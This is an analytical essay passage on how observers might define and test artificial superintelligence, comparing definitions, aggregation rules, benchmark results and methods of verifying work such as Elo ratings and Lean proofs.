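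A definition that accepts any lead over the best human removes the vague "far" of the older definitions. Under it, a system would also get credit for abilities that people lack, such as communicating with animals, because it would outperform everyone at them.

The percentile levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The rule matters because most adults cannot interpret a brain scan at all. A system can beat the median adult with very poor interpretations, but it needs real ability to beat the median radiologist. Morris and colleagues did not apply the rule consistently. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, which compares it with people in general instead of with people who can draw.

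At the Superhuman level it no longer matters in principle whom the testers choose, because the system must beat everybody. In practice they can test only a sample. Suppose that they pick 500 people at random and the system beats all of them. If a share $p$ of humanity could beat the system, the chance of picking none of those people is

$$(1-p)^{500}$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.6%. So the testers can be fairly confident that at most 0.6% of people are better than the system. But 0.6% of eight billion is 48 million people.

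Laboratories that each claim to have used "the best human" may also have set very different standards, depending on how many people they tested. If ability on a task follows a bell curve, the best of 10 randomly chosen people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A system that scored 2 standard deviations above the mean would usually beat the best of 10 and lose to the best of 100.

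Recruiting champions instead of sampling works in chess, where ratings show who the strongest players are, but there is no world ranking of midwives or tax lawyers. A champion's result on a single day is also partly luck, which is why ARC Prize stopped using the second-best human as its standard. To get a dependable result, testers need several strong performers to each make several attempts at every task.

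Morris and colleagues proposed no test but listed the questions one would have to settle. The main open question is which tasks to include and how many of them a system must master. They expected the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, because people are not good at everything either. They also left open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI, and thought the answer might vary by task. For example, they would prefer to judge a self-driving car's safety against that of a driver with modern safety aids, because that is what the car would replace.

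### Ten years of work by a research field

Genewein and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Levels of AGI*, require an ASI to beat large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The group can recruit from the entire human population and use either a single brilliant member or a team of the ideal size, whichever works best. An ASI that beats the group therefore also beats every individual.

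More concretely, the ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources available in 2010. The ASI must also be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it would have a year at most.

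The definition specifies a date because people can do more as their tools and education improve, and there is no natural point at which to stop counting the tools. In the extreme case, the humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task, so no system could ever qualify. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group restricted to 2010 technology could not do this within the ten years the definition allows. Recent history supports them, since it took about sixteen years and a global chip industry to get from 2010 technology to models that prove open mathematical conjectures, and those models still fall short of the definition.

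Fixing the date also prevents a system from losing its status just because people's tools improve, as it could under OpenAI's definition. But the standard becomes harder to reconstruct each year.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system would be an ASI if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They rejected it for two reasons. It might set the standard much higher, because people working with a powerful AI could keep contributing long after the AI had outperformed any group of unaided humans. It also encourages the mistaken idea that people would be obsolete. Even if they could no longer contribute any thinking, the system would still need them to direct it toward results that people find worthwhile.

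These objections are reasonable, but the rejected definition is easier to test. Testers could run the system alone, run it again with a team of today's experts, and see whether the team improves the result. They would not need to imagine what anyone could do in 2010. Only a tie would be hard to interpret, because the system might be too good for the team to improve on, or the team might have had poor instructions and too little time.

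Nobody could run the comparison that Genewein and colleagues chose. Over the decade, even 20,000 experts would put 200,000 person-years into each task, which would cost $20 billion at $100,000 per person per year. The experts would also have to forget everything discovered since 2010. Genewein and colleagues call the groups "hypothetical" and offer the definition to illustrate an idea, not as a protocol. They regard intelligence as a continuum, modeled on the Legg–Hutter score (a theoretical average over all computable tasks), and consider an exact threshold unnecessary for their purpose.

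An observer who wants a verdict must therefore estimate what the experts would have achieved. Two observers who agree completely about the machine might still reach different verdicts because one has more faith in large research programmes. Open problems provide some evidence, and Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Researchers had known the problem for years without solving it, so the system did better than they had. But presumably only a few specialists ever worked on it seriously, and they were not coordinating, so it is hard to tell from their record how 20,000 well-managed people would have done.

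Showing that a system is not an ASI is much easier than showing that it is. The group can always rely on its best member, so if one person reliably beats the system at a task, the system does not exceed the group at that task. A few hundred such people, each with a different kind of task, would be enough to show that the system does not win on "virtually all" of them. Observers could therefore agree for a long time that a system is not an ASI, but they would stop agreeing at the point when it might have become one.

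### What else an observer has to decide

Besides the comparison class, the coverage and the margin, these definitions leave several conditions open, including time. Genewein and colleagues require the machine to be faster, Chalmers does not count speed, and the others set no time limit for the machine or the humans.

None of the definitions limits spending on computing, so a system that needs $1 billion of computing for one answer can still be superintelligent. An observer who sets a limit could reach a different verdict on the same system. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, the billion-dollar answer would cost about a quarter of a million dollars after six years.

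A test can easily specify a budget and a deadline. Before he joined Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn the money into $1 million. Two observers who saw the same bank statement would probably agree on the result, although Morris and colleagues criticise the test as narrow, and it was meant for a stage well below superintelligence.

Observers also need to decide what counts as one system. The fast program from the earlier example does a thousand researcher-years of work in a year. If years of work add up, which is a crude assumption, 200 copies would match the 200,000 years of work of the smallest group that Genewein and colleagues have in mind. They would count the copies as one system, since in their view a single ASI may consist of millions of instances. Bostrom's 1998 definition allows networked computers but excludes companies because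 they are not intellects, and it is unclear whether a large group of copies would be more like a computer network or a company.

The definitions also leave open whether the system must act without a prompt. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, and they stress that people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control. An observer who agrees would not mark a model down for only answering questions. Adam Frank seemed to treat choosing problems as part of intelligence when he discussed OpenAI's mathematics papers, and an observer who shares that view would mark the model down.

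### One system under nine definitions

Imagine that testers have tried a system, X, on 1,000 cognitive tasks. It beats the median adult on 980 of them (98%), the best individual expert on 600 (60%) and the largest expert organisations on 50 (5%). Everyone accepts these results and the choice of tasks. The testers recorded only who won, and the experts worked without AI.

| Definition | Whom it must beat | On what | By how much | Is X superintelligent? |
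|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | No |
| Vinge | Humans | Not stated | Any lead | Cannot tell |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | No |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Humans | Virtually every domain | "Greatly" | Possibly, if "humans" means typical adults |
| Chalmers | The most intelligent human | One overall measure | The gap between that human and a mouse | Cannot tell |
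| Morris and colleagues | Every human | Most tasks | Any lead | Yes or no, depending on "most" |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | The smartest humans, with AI | Not stated | Any lead | Cannot tell |
| Meta | "Human capacity" | One field may be enough | Not stated | Yes, in some fields |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | A win in about a tenth of the time | No |

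X fails Good's definition most clearly, because it loses to somebody on 400 tasks and so does not surpass everyone at everything. It fails Bostrom's 1998 definition almost as clearly. But Bostrom wrote of fields, and the testers counted tasks. If X won six tasks out of ten in every field, an advocate could claim that it was ahead in every field, though it would be a stretch to call that "much smarter".

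The change from "the best human brains" to "humans" could reverse this verdict. X beats the median adult on 98% of tasks, which many people would accept as virtually all. But the median adult is a low standard for most specialised tasks, because they cannot do them at all. The testers also did not record the size of each win, so even an observer who accepts the median adult as the standard cannot yet tell whether X "greatly exceeds" it.

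Two careful readers of *Levels of AGI* could disagree about whether X is an ASI without either making a mistake. The paper requires a minimum performance over "most" tasks for each level. X outperforms the best expert on 60% of tasks, which is "most" in the ordinary sense, so it qualifies as an ASI. However, a footnote anticipates that the required share will be "a very high percentage", and on that basis X does not qualify.

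X almost certainly doesn't meet the definition from Genewein and colleagues. The 5% probably understates how well X would do under it, because the test used modern organisations with modern tools, whereas the definition limits organisations to what was available in 2010. X would presumably win more often against those, but its win rate would have to rise from 5% to nearly 100%, and it would also have to work about ten times faster. X easily meets their description of AGI, though, which requires only the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks.

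More testing would resolve some of the uncertain verdicts. Recording the size of each win would help testers apply the 2014 definition. They could also repeat the contests against experts who have AI assistants, as OpenAI's definition requires, but someone would first have to decide which assistants to allow and how many tasks X must win. More testing of X could not settle the verdict under Vinge's definition, which has no threshold, or under Chalmers', which needs a scale that covers a mouse, a human and X.

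## How results on many tasks become one verdict

The testers of system X had an easy job because everyone accepted their list of 1,000 tasks and they counted each task equally. Real observers have no agreed list, so to decide whether a system beats people on "virtually all tasks", they have to choose the tasks, decide how much each one counts, and adopt a rule that turns hundreds of results into a single yes or no.

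*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls the list of tasks meant by "any intellectual task" open-ended, and warns that a very large collection of narrow skills could come close to covering it while lacking whatever people meant by general intelligence. Developers can train a system on every item if testers publish a fixed list, but if the list stays open, a critic can always add a task that the system fails.

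### Weights that reverse a verdict

Suppose observers agree on four families of tasks and require a system to beat the best human experts on 90% of tasks overall. One observer weights the families by how much they contribute to new technology, and another by how many hours people spend on them. Both choices are reasonable. The figures below are for two imaginary systems, Y and Z.

| Family | Weight by technology | Weight by hours | Y's win rate | Z's win rate |
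|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | 40% | 5% | 99% | 80% |
| Software | 40% | 10% | 98% | 85% |
| Advice and administration | 10% | 50% | 88% | 96% |
| Interpreting images | 10% | 35% | 70% | 97% |
| **Overall, by technology** | | | 95% (pass) | 85% (fail) |
| **Overall, by hours** | | | 83% (fail) | 94% (pass) |

The two observers agree on every result and still disagree about both systems. If they weighted every task family equally, the verdict would still depend on how the tasks were divided into families. With the current four families, both systems narrowly fail, Y with 88.8% and Z with 89.5%. But if someone splits software into writing code and finding bugs, and the win rates in each half stay the same, Y's average over the five families rises to 90.6% and it passes.

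*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument about the phrase "human-level intelligence". It finds no canonical distribution of tasks, no agreed way to aggregate abilities and no fixed budget of resources, and concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison rather than a property that a theory can define. That would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to discover the correct weights, but less so for an operational definition, which can set them by convention. Thermometers agreed better once people adopted conventions for the vessel and pressure used to fix the boiling point of water. Observers must choose the weights before they see the results, though, because afterwards anyone can work out which weights produce which verdict.

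The pass mark also depends on the quality of the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In 16 of them, the reference answer was wrong or physically impossible. A flawless physicist would therefore score about 84% on those 99 questions. With a pass mark of 90%, a system could pass only by reproducing some of the errors.

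### An average over every computable task

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter found a way to avoid choosing tasks, which was to include all the tasks that a computer could simulate. Their score for an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, described as a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen so far.
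- $\mu$ is an environment, meaning a simulated world together with a rule for handing out rewards. A game of chess against a particular opponent would be one.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
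- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of all these weighted rewards, is the agent's intelligence.

An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits gets a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the score, so an agent gains far more from doing slightly better at a trivial pattern-guessing game than from mastering a task as complex as running a hospital.

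Nobody can compute the score exactly, because each environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program. To confirm that a program is the shortest, testers would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those never stop running, and no general procedure can identify all the programs that never stop. Testers can only report the shortest program found so far. If someone finds a shorter one, that environment's weight rises, and the estimated score may change even though the agent has not.

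The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Genewein and colleagues explain that theorists often ignore this choice because any such machine can imitate any other using an interpreter program of fixed length. A fixed length hardly matters in the limit, but the weights fall exponentially with program length, so if the interpreter is 100 bits long, switching machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

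AIXI is the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that an AIXI built for one machine can come close to the lowest possible score on another. They also showed that for any computable agent, however simple, there is a machine on which it scores close to the maximum. Two observers who use different machines could therefore agree about everything an agent does and still put it at opposite ends of the scale. The machines that produce such extremes are contrived, and most people would reject them, but the formula gives no reason to prefer one machine to another. The observers therefore still have to choose how to weight the tasks.

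Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, do not intend to use the score literally. They value it mainly because it has an upper limit. Definitions that compare a machine with people give no guidance once people are far behind, but this scale continues up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans accordingly. AIXI is uncomputable, so real systems can only approach it.

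In this theory, breadth matters because a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI will eventually win if testers keep broadening the set and both have had the same data. Since AIXI is a learning method, testers should compare it with the procedure that trains a language model, judged over a whole lifetime of learning, rather than with one finished model on one day.

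Critics reply that an average over all computable worlds is a poor guide to usefulness in the actual world. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the set to tasks "of current and future human interest". This would make the score more relevant, but someone would again have to decide which tasks interest people and how much.

### A finite test with a pass mark

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (November 2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite test battery, divided into families of at least five tasks. Testers calculate the margin described earlier, $m = \bar{d}/(s/\sqrt{n})$, for each family, and the system passes the family if $m$ is at least 2. Coverage is the share of families it passes.

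Because $m$ grows with the number of tasks, $n$, even a system with a 1-point lead passes if the test is long enough, as the earlier example showed. On a short test, a system with a large lead can fail. For example, a system that leads by 20 points with a spread of 25 fails on five tasks because its margin is only 1.8.

Testers could repair this by fixing a minimum lead, $L$, and asking whether the evidence clearly shows at least that much:

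$$\bar{d} - \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}} \geq L$$

If $L$ is 10 points, a system with a 1-point lead fails however long the test is. The system that leads by 20 points passes once the test has 25 tasks. More testing now makes the verdict more certain without making the standard easier to meet. But somebody has to defend the choice of 10 points, which is the old argument about how large a lead "far exceeds" requires.

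The coverage rule is also ambiguous. It requires at least 95% coverage but also a margin of 2 in every family, which implies 100% coverage. The paper notes this in a remark and keeps the 95% "as a reminder". Yet it also offers a proof that certain self-improving agents will eventually become superintelligent, and that proof treats a 95% subset of families as sufficient. A system that passes 19 families out of 20 would be superintelligent on one reading and not on the other.

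The choice between these readings matters even for a system that is ahead in every family. If it has a 95% chance of clearing the margin in each of 20 families, and the results are independent, it would pass all 20 only 36% of the time but at least 19 of them 74% of the time. A rule that allows no failures becomes harder to satisfy with each family that testers add, because each one is another chance to fail through bad luck.

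Superior performance is only one of six conditions. The system must also keep improving itself, with returns that do not diminish in at least 80% of families. It must score at least 0.9 out of 1 on coordination, on the accuracy of its stated probabilities, on economic output and, if it has a body, on physical action. It must integrate new tools or revise itself at a high enough rate, and its overall index must be two large steps above its level as an AGI. A system that far surpassed every expert at everything but never modified itself would be superintelligent by Good's or Bostrom's definition, but it would fail on this scale.

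The paper also lets testers replace the teams of human experts with the best existing automated systems, so some comparisons could include no people. A system could then pass by beating other AI systems, or fail because a rival was equally superhuman.

Nobody can yet run the test. The paper is explicitly theoretical and contains no tasks or evaluations of real agents. Whoever builds the battery must first choose the families, the reference points for each ability and several numerical thresholds, so two laboratories could follow the paper faithfully and build different tests.

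### What ASI-Bench scores would show

ASI-Bench is an existing benchmark with superintelligence in its name. In *ASI-BENCH* (August 2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe its 60 research projects in 11 fields, from mathematics and chemistry to robotics. They started with more than 1,300 ideas and spent over 31,000 hours of human work on writing, reviewing and testing the tasks.

Every project comes in four versions with the same data, goal and scoring, but different amounts of help. In one project, the system gets snapshots of a complicated, changing pattern and must predict what it will look like later. Version B1 provides the governing equation and the numerical method, step by step. B2 describes the type of equation and names suitable methods, but leaves the procedure to the system. B3 provides only the data and the goal. B4 adds distractions to B3, including unsuitable suggestions and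 chatter about sports.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 pairings of a model with an agent program, which is software that lets the model run code and work through a project. The table compares the average result with the results of two of the strongest models.

| Version | Average of 18 | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1: full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| B2: method only | 29.1 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
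| B3: goal and data | 26.6 | 51.6 | 40.7 |
| B4: goal, data and distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 | 42.4 |

Scores fall sharply when the systems are not given the detailed procedure, but having to choose the method as well accounts for only about 2.5 points of the 24-point drop. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a known method into a working procedure. The small effect of choosing the method complicates their description of the test, because they use that choice to measure innovation.

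The table also gives a real example of how weights affect a comparison. The two models score almost the same on B1, but GPT-5.6 leads by 11 points on B3, although the Claude figures come from a single run. An observer who wants a capable assistant might consider them equal, while one who wants an independent scientist would prefer GPT-5.6. The overall score weights the four versions equally, so half of it comes from versions in which people supply at least the method.

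A model's score also depends on the agent program used with it. Kimi K2.7 averaged 19.7 with one program and 27.3 with another, so a verdict on a model is incomplete unless it specifies the program.

None of these numbers has a pass mark, and Zhou and colleagues report no scores for people who attempted the projects under the same conditions. Each task's contributor writes a script that generates the reference result and chooses how to weight the scoring criteria. A system with full marks would therefore have independently reproduced 60 results that specialists already knew how to obtain. That would be strong evidence of expert ability in computational science, but it could not show that the system is better than the experts, because the scoring gives no credit for going beyond the reference result.

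Low scores are more informative. If specialists can produce a result and a system repeatedly cannot, the system does not yet beat specialists at that kind of work. The scores from August therefore count against calling those 18 combinations superintelligent under any definition that covers scientific research. They do not establish whether later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, are superintelligent.

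### Noah Smith's case that it is already here

All these proposals count weakness at some tasks as a reason not to call an AI superintelligent. The economist Noah Smith rejected that assumption in his early 2026 essay *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He accepted that AI is "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, but pointed out that people are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and Smith's rabbit can distinguish sounds better than he can, yet nobody concludes from this that humans are not truly intelligent.

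Computers already had superhuman speed and memory, and Smith thought language models had added the one thing they lacked, the ability to handle language and concepts about as well as people. Together, these abilities let AI read a whole scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, which no human can do. He accepted that AI might never become much better than people at taste or judgement, but did not think this mattered.

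He also objected to how people choose the tasks. Tests such as ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam concentrate on things that computers could not do in 2021. A century ago, most people would have counted fast calculation and a vast memory as signs of intelligence, but people stopped counting them once machines had them. If testers keep removing whatever machines do well, the remaining tasks will always make machines look weak.

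This is a good argument against building a battery only from current failures. But another reason to leave out arithmetic and memory is that anyone with a laptop already has them. If the humans in the comparison may use ordinary computers, much of the advantage that Smith describes disappears. The remaining advantage is the ability to combine that speed and memory with understanding, and it is harder to say how far ahead of an expert with a computer this put the AI of early 2026.

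The comparison with animals shows that losing at a few narrow tasks does not disqualify a mind from being superintelligent, so a definition that required winning at every task would be too strict. But it does not show how many losses are too many. Humans lose to chimpanzees at a handful of tasks, whereas Smith conceded that AI was only about as good as people at a large part of human mental work.

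Readers of Noahpinion, Smith's newsletter, objected further in the comments. One argued that superintelligence normally means a *general* intelligence more powerful than a human one, which rules out a system well below human level at many common-sense tasks. Another asked why scientists were still working if they could tell a superintelligent machine to do their jobs. A scientist who used the models every day reported that they made "bone-headed assumptions" that no human would make. Several thought machines lacked any sense of which questions were worth pursuing.

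Better models have weakened some of the factual complaints. One commenter had never heard of an AI translating a published mathematics paper into Lean on the first attempt. By October, Lean had verified the whole proof for 42% of OpenAI's new results. The objection about common-sense tasks is partly about definitions, and further progress in mathematics will not resolve it.

The same reader who made that objection also suggested why people expect a single verdict. In computer science, there are large classes of problems for which a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all. If intelligence worked like that, testers could pick any sufficiently hard task and ignore the rest, and the choice of weights would hardly matter. The uneven abilities of current systems are evidence that their intelligence does not work this way. A gold medal in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that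 the same system can plan a project or count the objects in a photograph.

In a later Noahpinion post, Smith observed that AI had not yet significantly disrupted employment and that productivity growth was decent but not amazing. He quoted Clifford Sosin's view that superintelligence had arrived but had "turned out to be kind of incremental". A critic could reply that a technology with such modest effects is not superintelligence. Neither remark is enough to determine whether the definition applies, because slow adoption would also explain the figures.

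### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the kind of weakness that Smith's critics had in mind. The test has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

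Kelly and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a family of task variations counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in four tries, all five reached 100%. When the model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all the variations, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

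An observer could therefore report 100%, 97% or 86% for much the same group of models on the same questions. Part of the gap arises because a model with an independent 97% chance on each of four questions gets all four right only 89% of the time. A person who is right 99% of the time would likewise get all four right only 96% of the time, so comparing a model's consistency score with a human's score on single tries would be unfair.

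The results also do not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it overrepresents them. It is the reverse of Smith's complaint, because the testers chose questions partly for how bad a failure would make machines look.

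Even so, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than it did with text and symbols. Errors concentrated in one ability look more like a real gap in coverage than random slips that testers could dismiss as noise.

### The worst result, the average or the best

Judging a system by its best result on any task is clearly too generous, because a chess engine would count as superintelligent, and so would the computer that helped prove the four-colour theorem in the 1970s. Smith cites that proof as a mental task that humans could not do, but his case for superintelligence rests on what language models added later.

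An average over tasks lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. How completely it does so depends on the formula. The Kardashev-style scale rates ten abilities from 0 to 1 and combines them with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so that a zero for any ability makes the whole index zero. It also offers an optional penalty for uneven profiles. Consider a system with a perfect 1 for nine abilities and 0.1 for the tenth. With equal weights and the default penalty, its index is:

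| Rule | Index |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.91 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 |
| Geometric mean with the penalty for unevenness | 0.25 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 |

With a pass mark of 0.9, the system passes only under the ordinary average. The choice of rule depends on whether other abilities can substitute for the missing one, which varies by task, so it can't be made by looking at the system alone.

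Within a single task, the weakest ability often decides the result. A system that can design a brilliant experiment but cannot keep track of its samples will not finish the experiment. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) approximates this with a "soft minimum", a statistic that gives the most weight to the weakest ability a task requires. It reports each system as a profile of eight abilities instead of a single grade. The profiles were broadly similar, with memory for facts, language and social cognition among the strongest abilities, and planning and object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist) among the weakest. An employer can compare such a profile with the demands of a particular job. Two observers could also agree on a system's profile even if they disagree about what counts as "superintelligence".

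A system's lowest score across tasks is a poor basis for the verdict. Any system will get some question wrong if testers search long enough, as would any person or university. A single faulty answer key would also disqualify a system. Hendrycks and colleagues can require full marks in all ten of their domains because each domain pools many tasks and the standard is one well-educated adult. The same rule would be much harder to justify when the standard is superiority over the best experts.

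Repeated attempts at the same task need a separate scoring rule, which should depend on the task. A mathematician can let a system try a problem a hundred times and keep the one valid proof, so only the best attempt matters. When a system reads X-rays without supervision, every reading matters, so a consistency score is more appropriate. Using the best attempt for both tasks could hide dangerous errors in the X-ray readings, while using consistency for both could leave a real mathematical discovery uncounted.

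The phrase "virtually all tasks" fits none of the simple rules, because it requires a certain share of successes and allows a few failures. Testers could make it operational by requiring a minimum lead over the experts in, say, 95% of families, and at least the level of a typical adult in the rest. The typical-adult floor would exclude a system that was helpless at something everybody can do, but would not require it to be superhuman at choosing a restaurant. On the evidence of early 2026, Smith's superintelligence would fail this test, because he claimed only rough equality with people over much of the range. The newest models might meet the floor, since they answer at least 96% of the First Exam's questions correctly on a single try. The lead over experts in 95% of families is harder to achieve, and no existing battery measures it.

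## Judging work that exceeds the judges' own ability

People who judge whether a system has reached AGI can compare its work with work that they, or someone they can ask, already know how to do. They lose this advantage with superintelligence, because a system that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks is better than any of its judges at most of the work, and possibly at judging that work too. One could therefore argue that no test would lead observers to agree, however carefully its designers chose the tasks and weights.

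### The argument from the observers' limits

Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent system does better than any human observer at nearly every cognitive task.
2. An observer can judge a piece of work correctly only if they could do work of the same quality.
3. Therefore no human observer can correctly judge most of the system's work.
4. Observers who cannot judge the work correctly will not agree about it.
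5. Therefore human observers will not agree on whether the system is superintelligent.

Step 1 follows from any definition that compares the system with the best humans. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is false as a general rule. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 2,491, but anyone can check the answer "47 and 53" with one multiplication. Step 2 is more plausible for a weak chess player who cannot tell whether a grandmaster's quiet move is brilliant or a blunder, though even that player can see who wins the game.

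Step 4 is also doubtful. Ten people without medical training may all prefer the more fluent of two diagnoses and all be wrong. When observers lack the expertise to judge the work, their agreement may therefore not be evidence that they are right.

The argument that observers cannot judge work beyond their own ability assumes that they have to measure how good the work is. To call a system superintelligent is to compare it with human experts, so observers often need to know only that the system did better, not how good either was. The argument therefore works only for tasks where nobody can tell better work from worse without being able to do the task. The number of such tasks depends on how people check each kind of work.

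### Games and software

Chess is the easiest case because the rules decide who wins. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns results into a prediction:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two players' ratings, and $E_A$ is player A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. If the ratings are equal, $E_A = 0.5$. If A's rating is 800 points higher, the exponent is −2, so $E_A = 1/1.01$, or about 0.99. An observer can count the points without being good at chess.

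Elo ratings give "far exceeds" a meaning that most test scores lack, since an 800-point gap predicts a 99% score for the stronger player anywhere on the scale. Observers could agree beforehand that a lead of 800 points over the world champion counts as "far".

Beyond that point, however, the champion is no longer much use as an opponent. Over 100 games against the champion, an engine with an 800-point lead should score about 99 points and one with a 1,600-point lead about 99.99, so the results would hardly distinguish them. Testers can instead have the engines play each other, and the stronger one should win 99% of the points. They then have to assume that the stronger engine's lead over the weaker one can be added to the weaker one's lead over the champion, which is reasonable in chess as long as neither engine has a weakness that only one kind of opponent exploits.

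Observers can check software by running it. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which would let an ordinary user take over the machine. A working attack proves the flaw exists, even to someone who would never have found it.

The draft patches from the same run are harder to judge, because a patch can stop an attack and still make the program worse. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes it studied, all of which had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Two observers could therefore disagree about a programming system if one trusts the tests and the other trusts the maintainers.

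### Mathematics and the proof checker

Checking a long proof by hand takes expertise and time. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result. The proof assistant Lean, introduced in 2013, reduces this problem. Someone rewrites the proof as code, and Lean checks that every step follows from earlier ones. An observer who trusts Lean can accept the proof without understanding it.

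OpenAI's October release is the largest trial of this so far. Around 45% of its 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew contained a sign error, and none had Lean code. This is to be expected if the check works, since Lean catches sign errors, but three papers are too few to prove much.

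A paper with "some Lean code" may not have a formal proof of its main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves a corollary, which is impressive in itself, but not the main theorem.

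When the code does state a main theorem, someone has to confirm that it is the right one. The blog post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Lean accepts this version as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake is harmless because Lean would reject any attempt to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong claim.

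A mathematician who knows Lean can spot such a mistake in two lines. Spotting one is much harder in the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that a system from the company Axiom recently proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

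Observers must also run the check themselves, or trust someone who has. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the post's author to look at them. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. So observers may need help from the company whose system they are judging. Lean itself can also have faults. Its developers have had to fix a "soundness bug", a kind of flaw that could let it accept a false proof.

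Even so, Lean is not weak evidence. The author expects OpenAI's code to pass the remaining tests but notes that in many cases nobody had yet carried them out. These tests are finite, and a competent person can do them without being able to find the proof, so they count strongly against step 2.

Lean checks only whether a theorem follows from the definitions, which is just part of a mathematician's work. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI systems compiled that ranking. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot tell how much people steered the rest. Two observers could accept every theorem and still disagree about whether the system is a better mathematician than the best humans.

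### Waiting for the outcome

Observers can judge a system's forecasts by comparing them with what happened, even if they have no idea how the system reached them. A common measure is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Observers can calculate the system's average score and compare it with an expert's.

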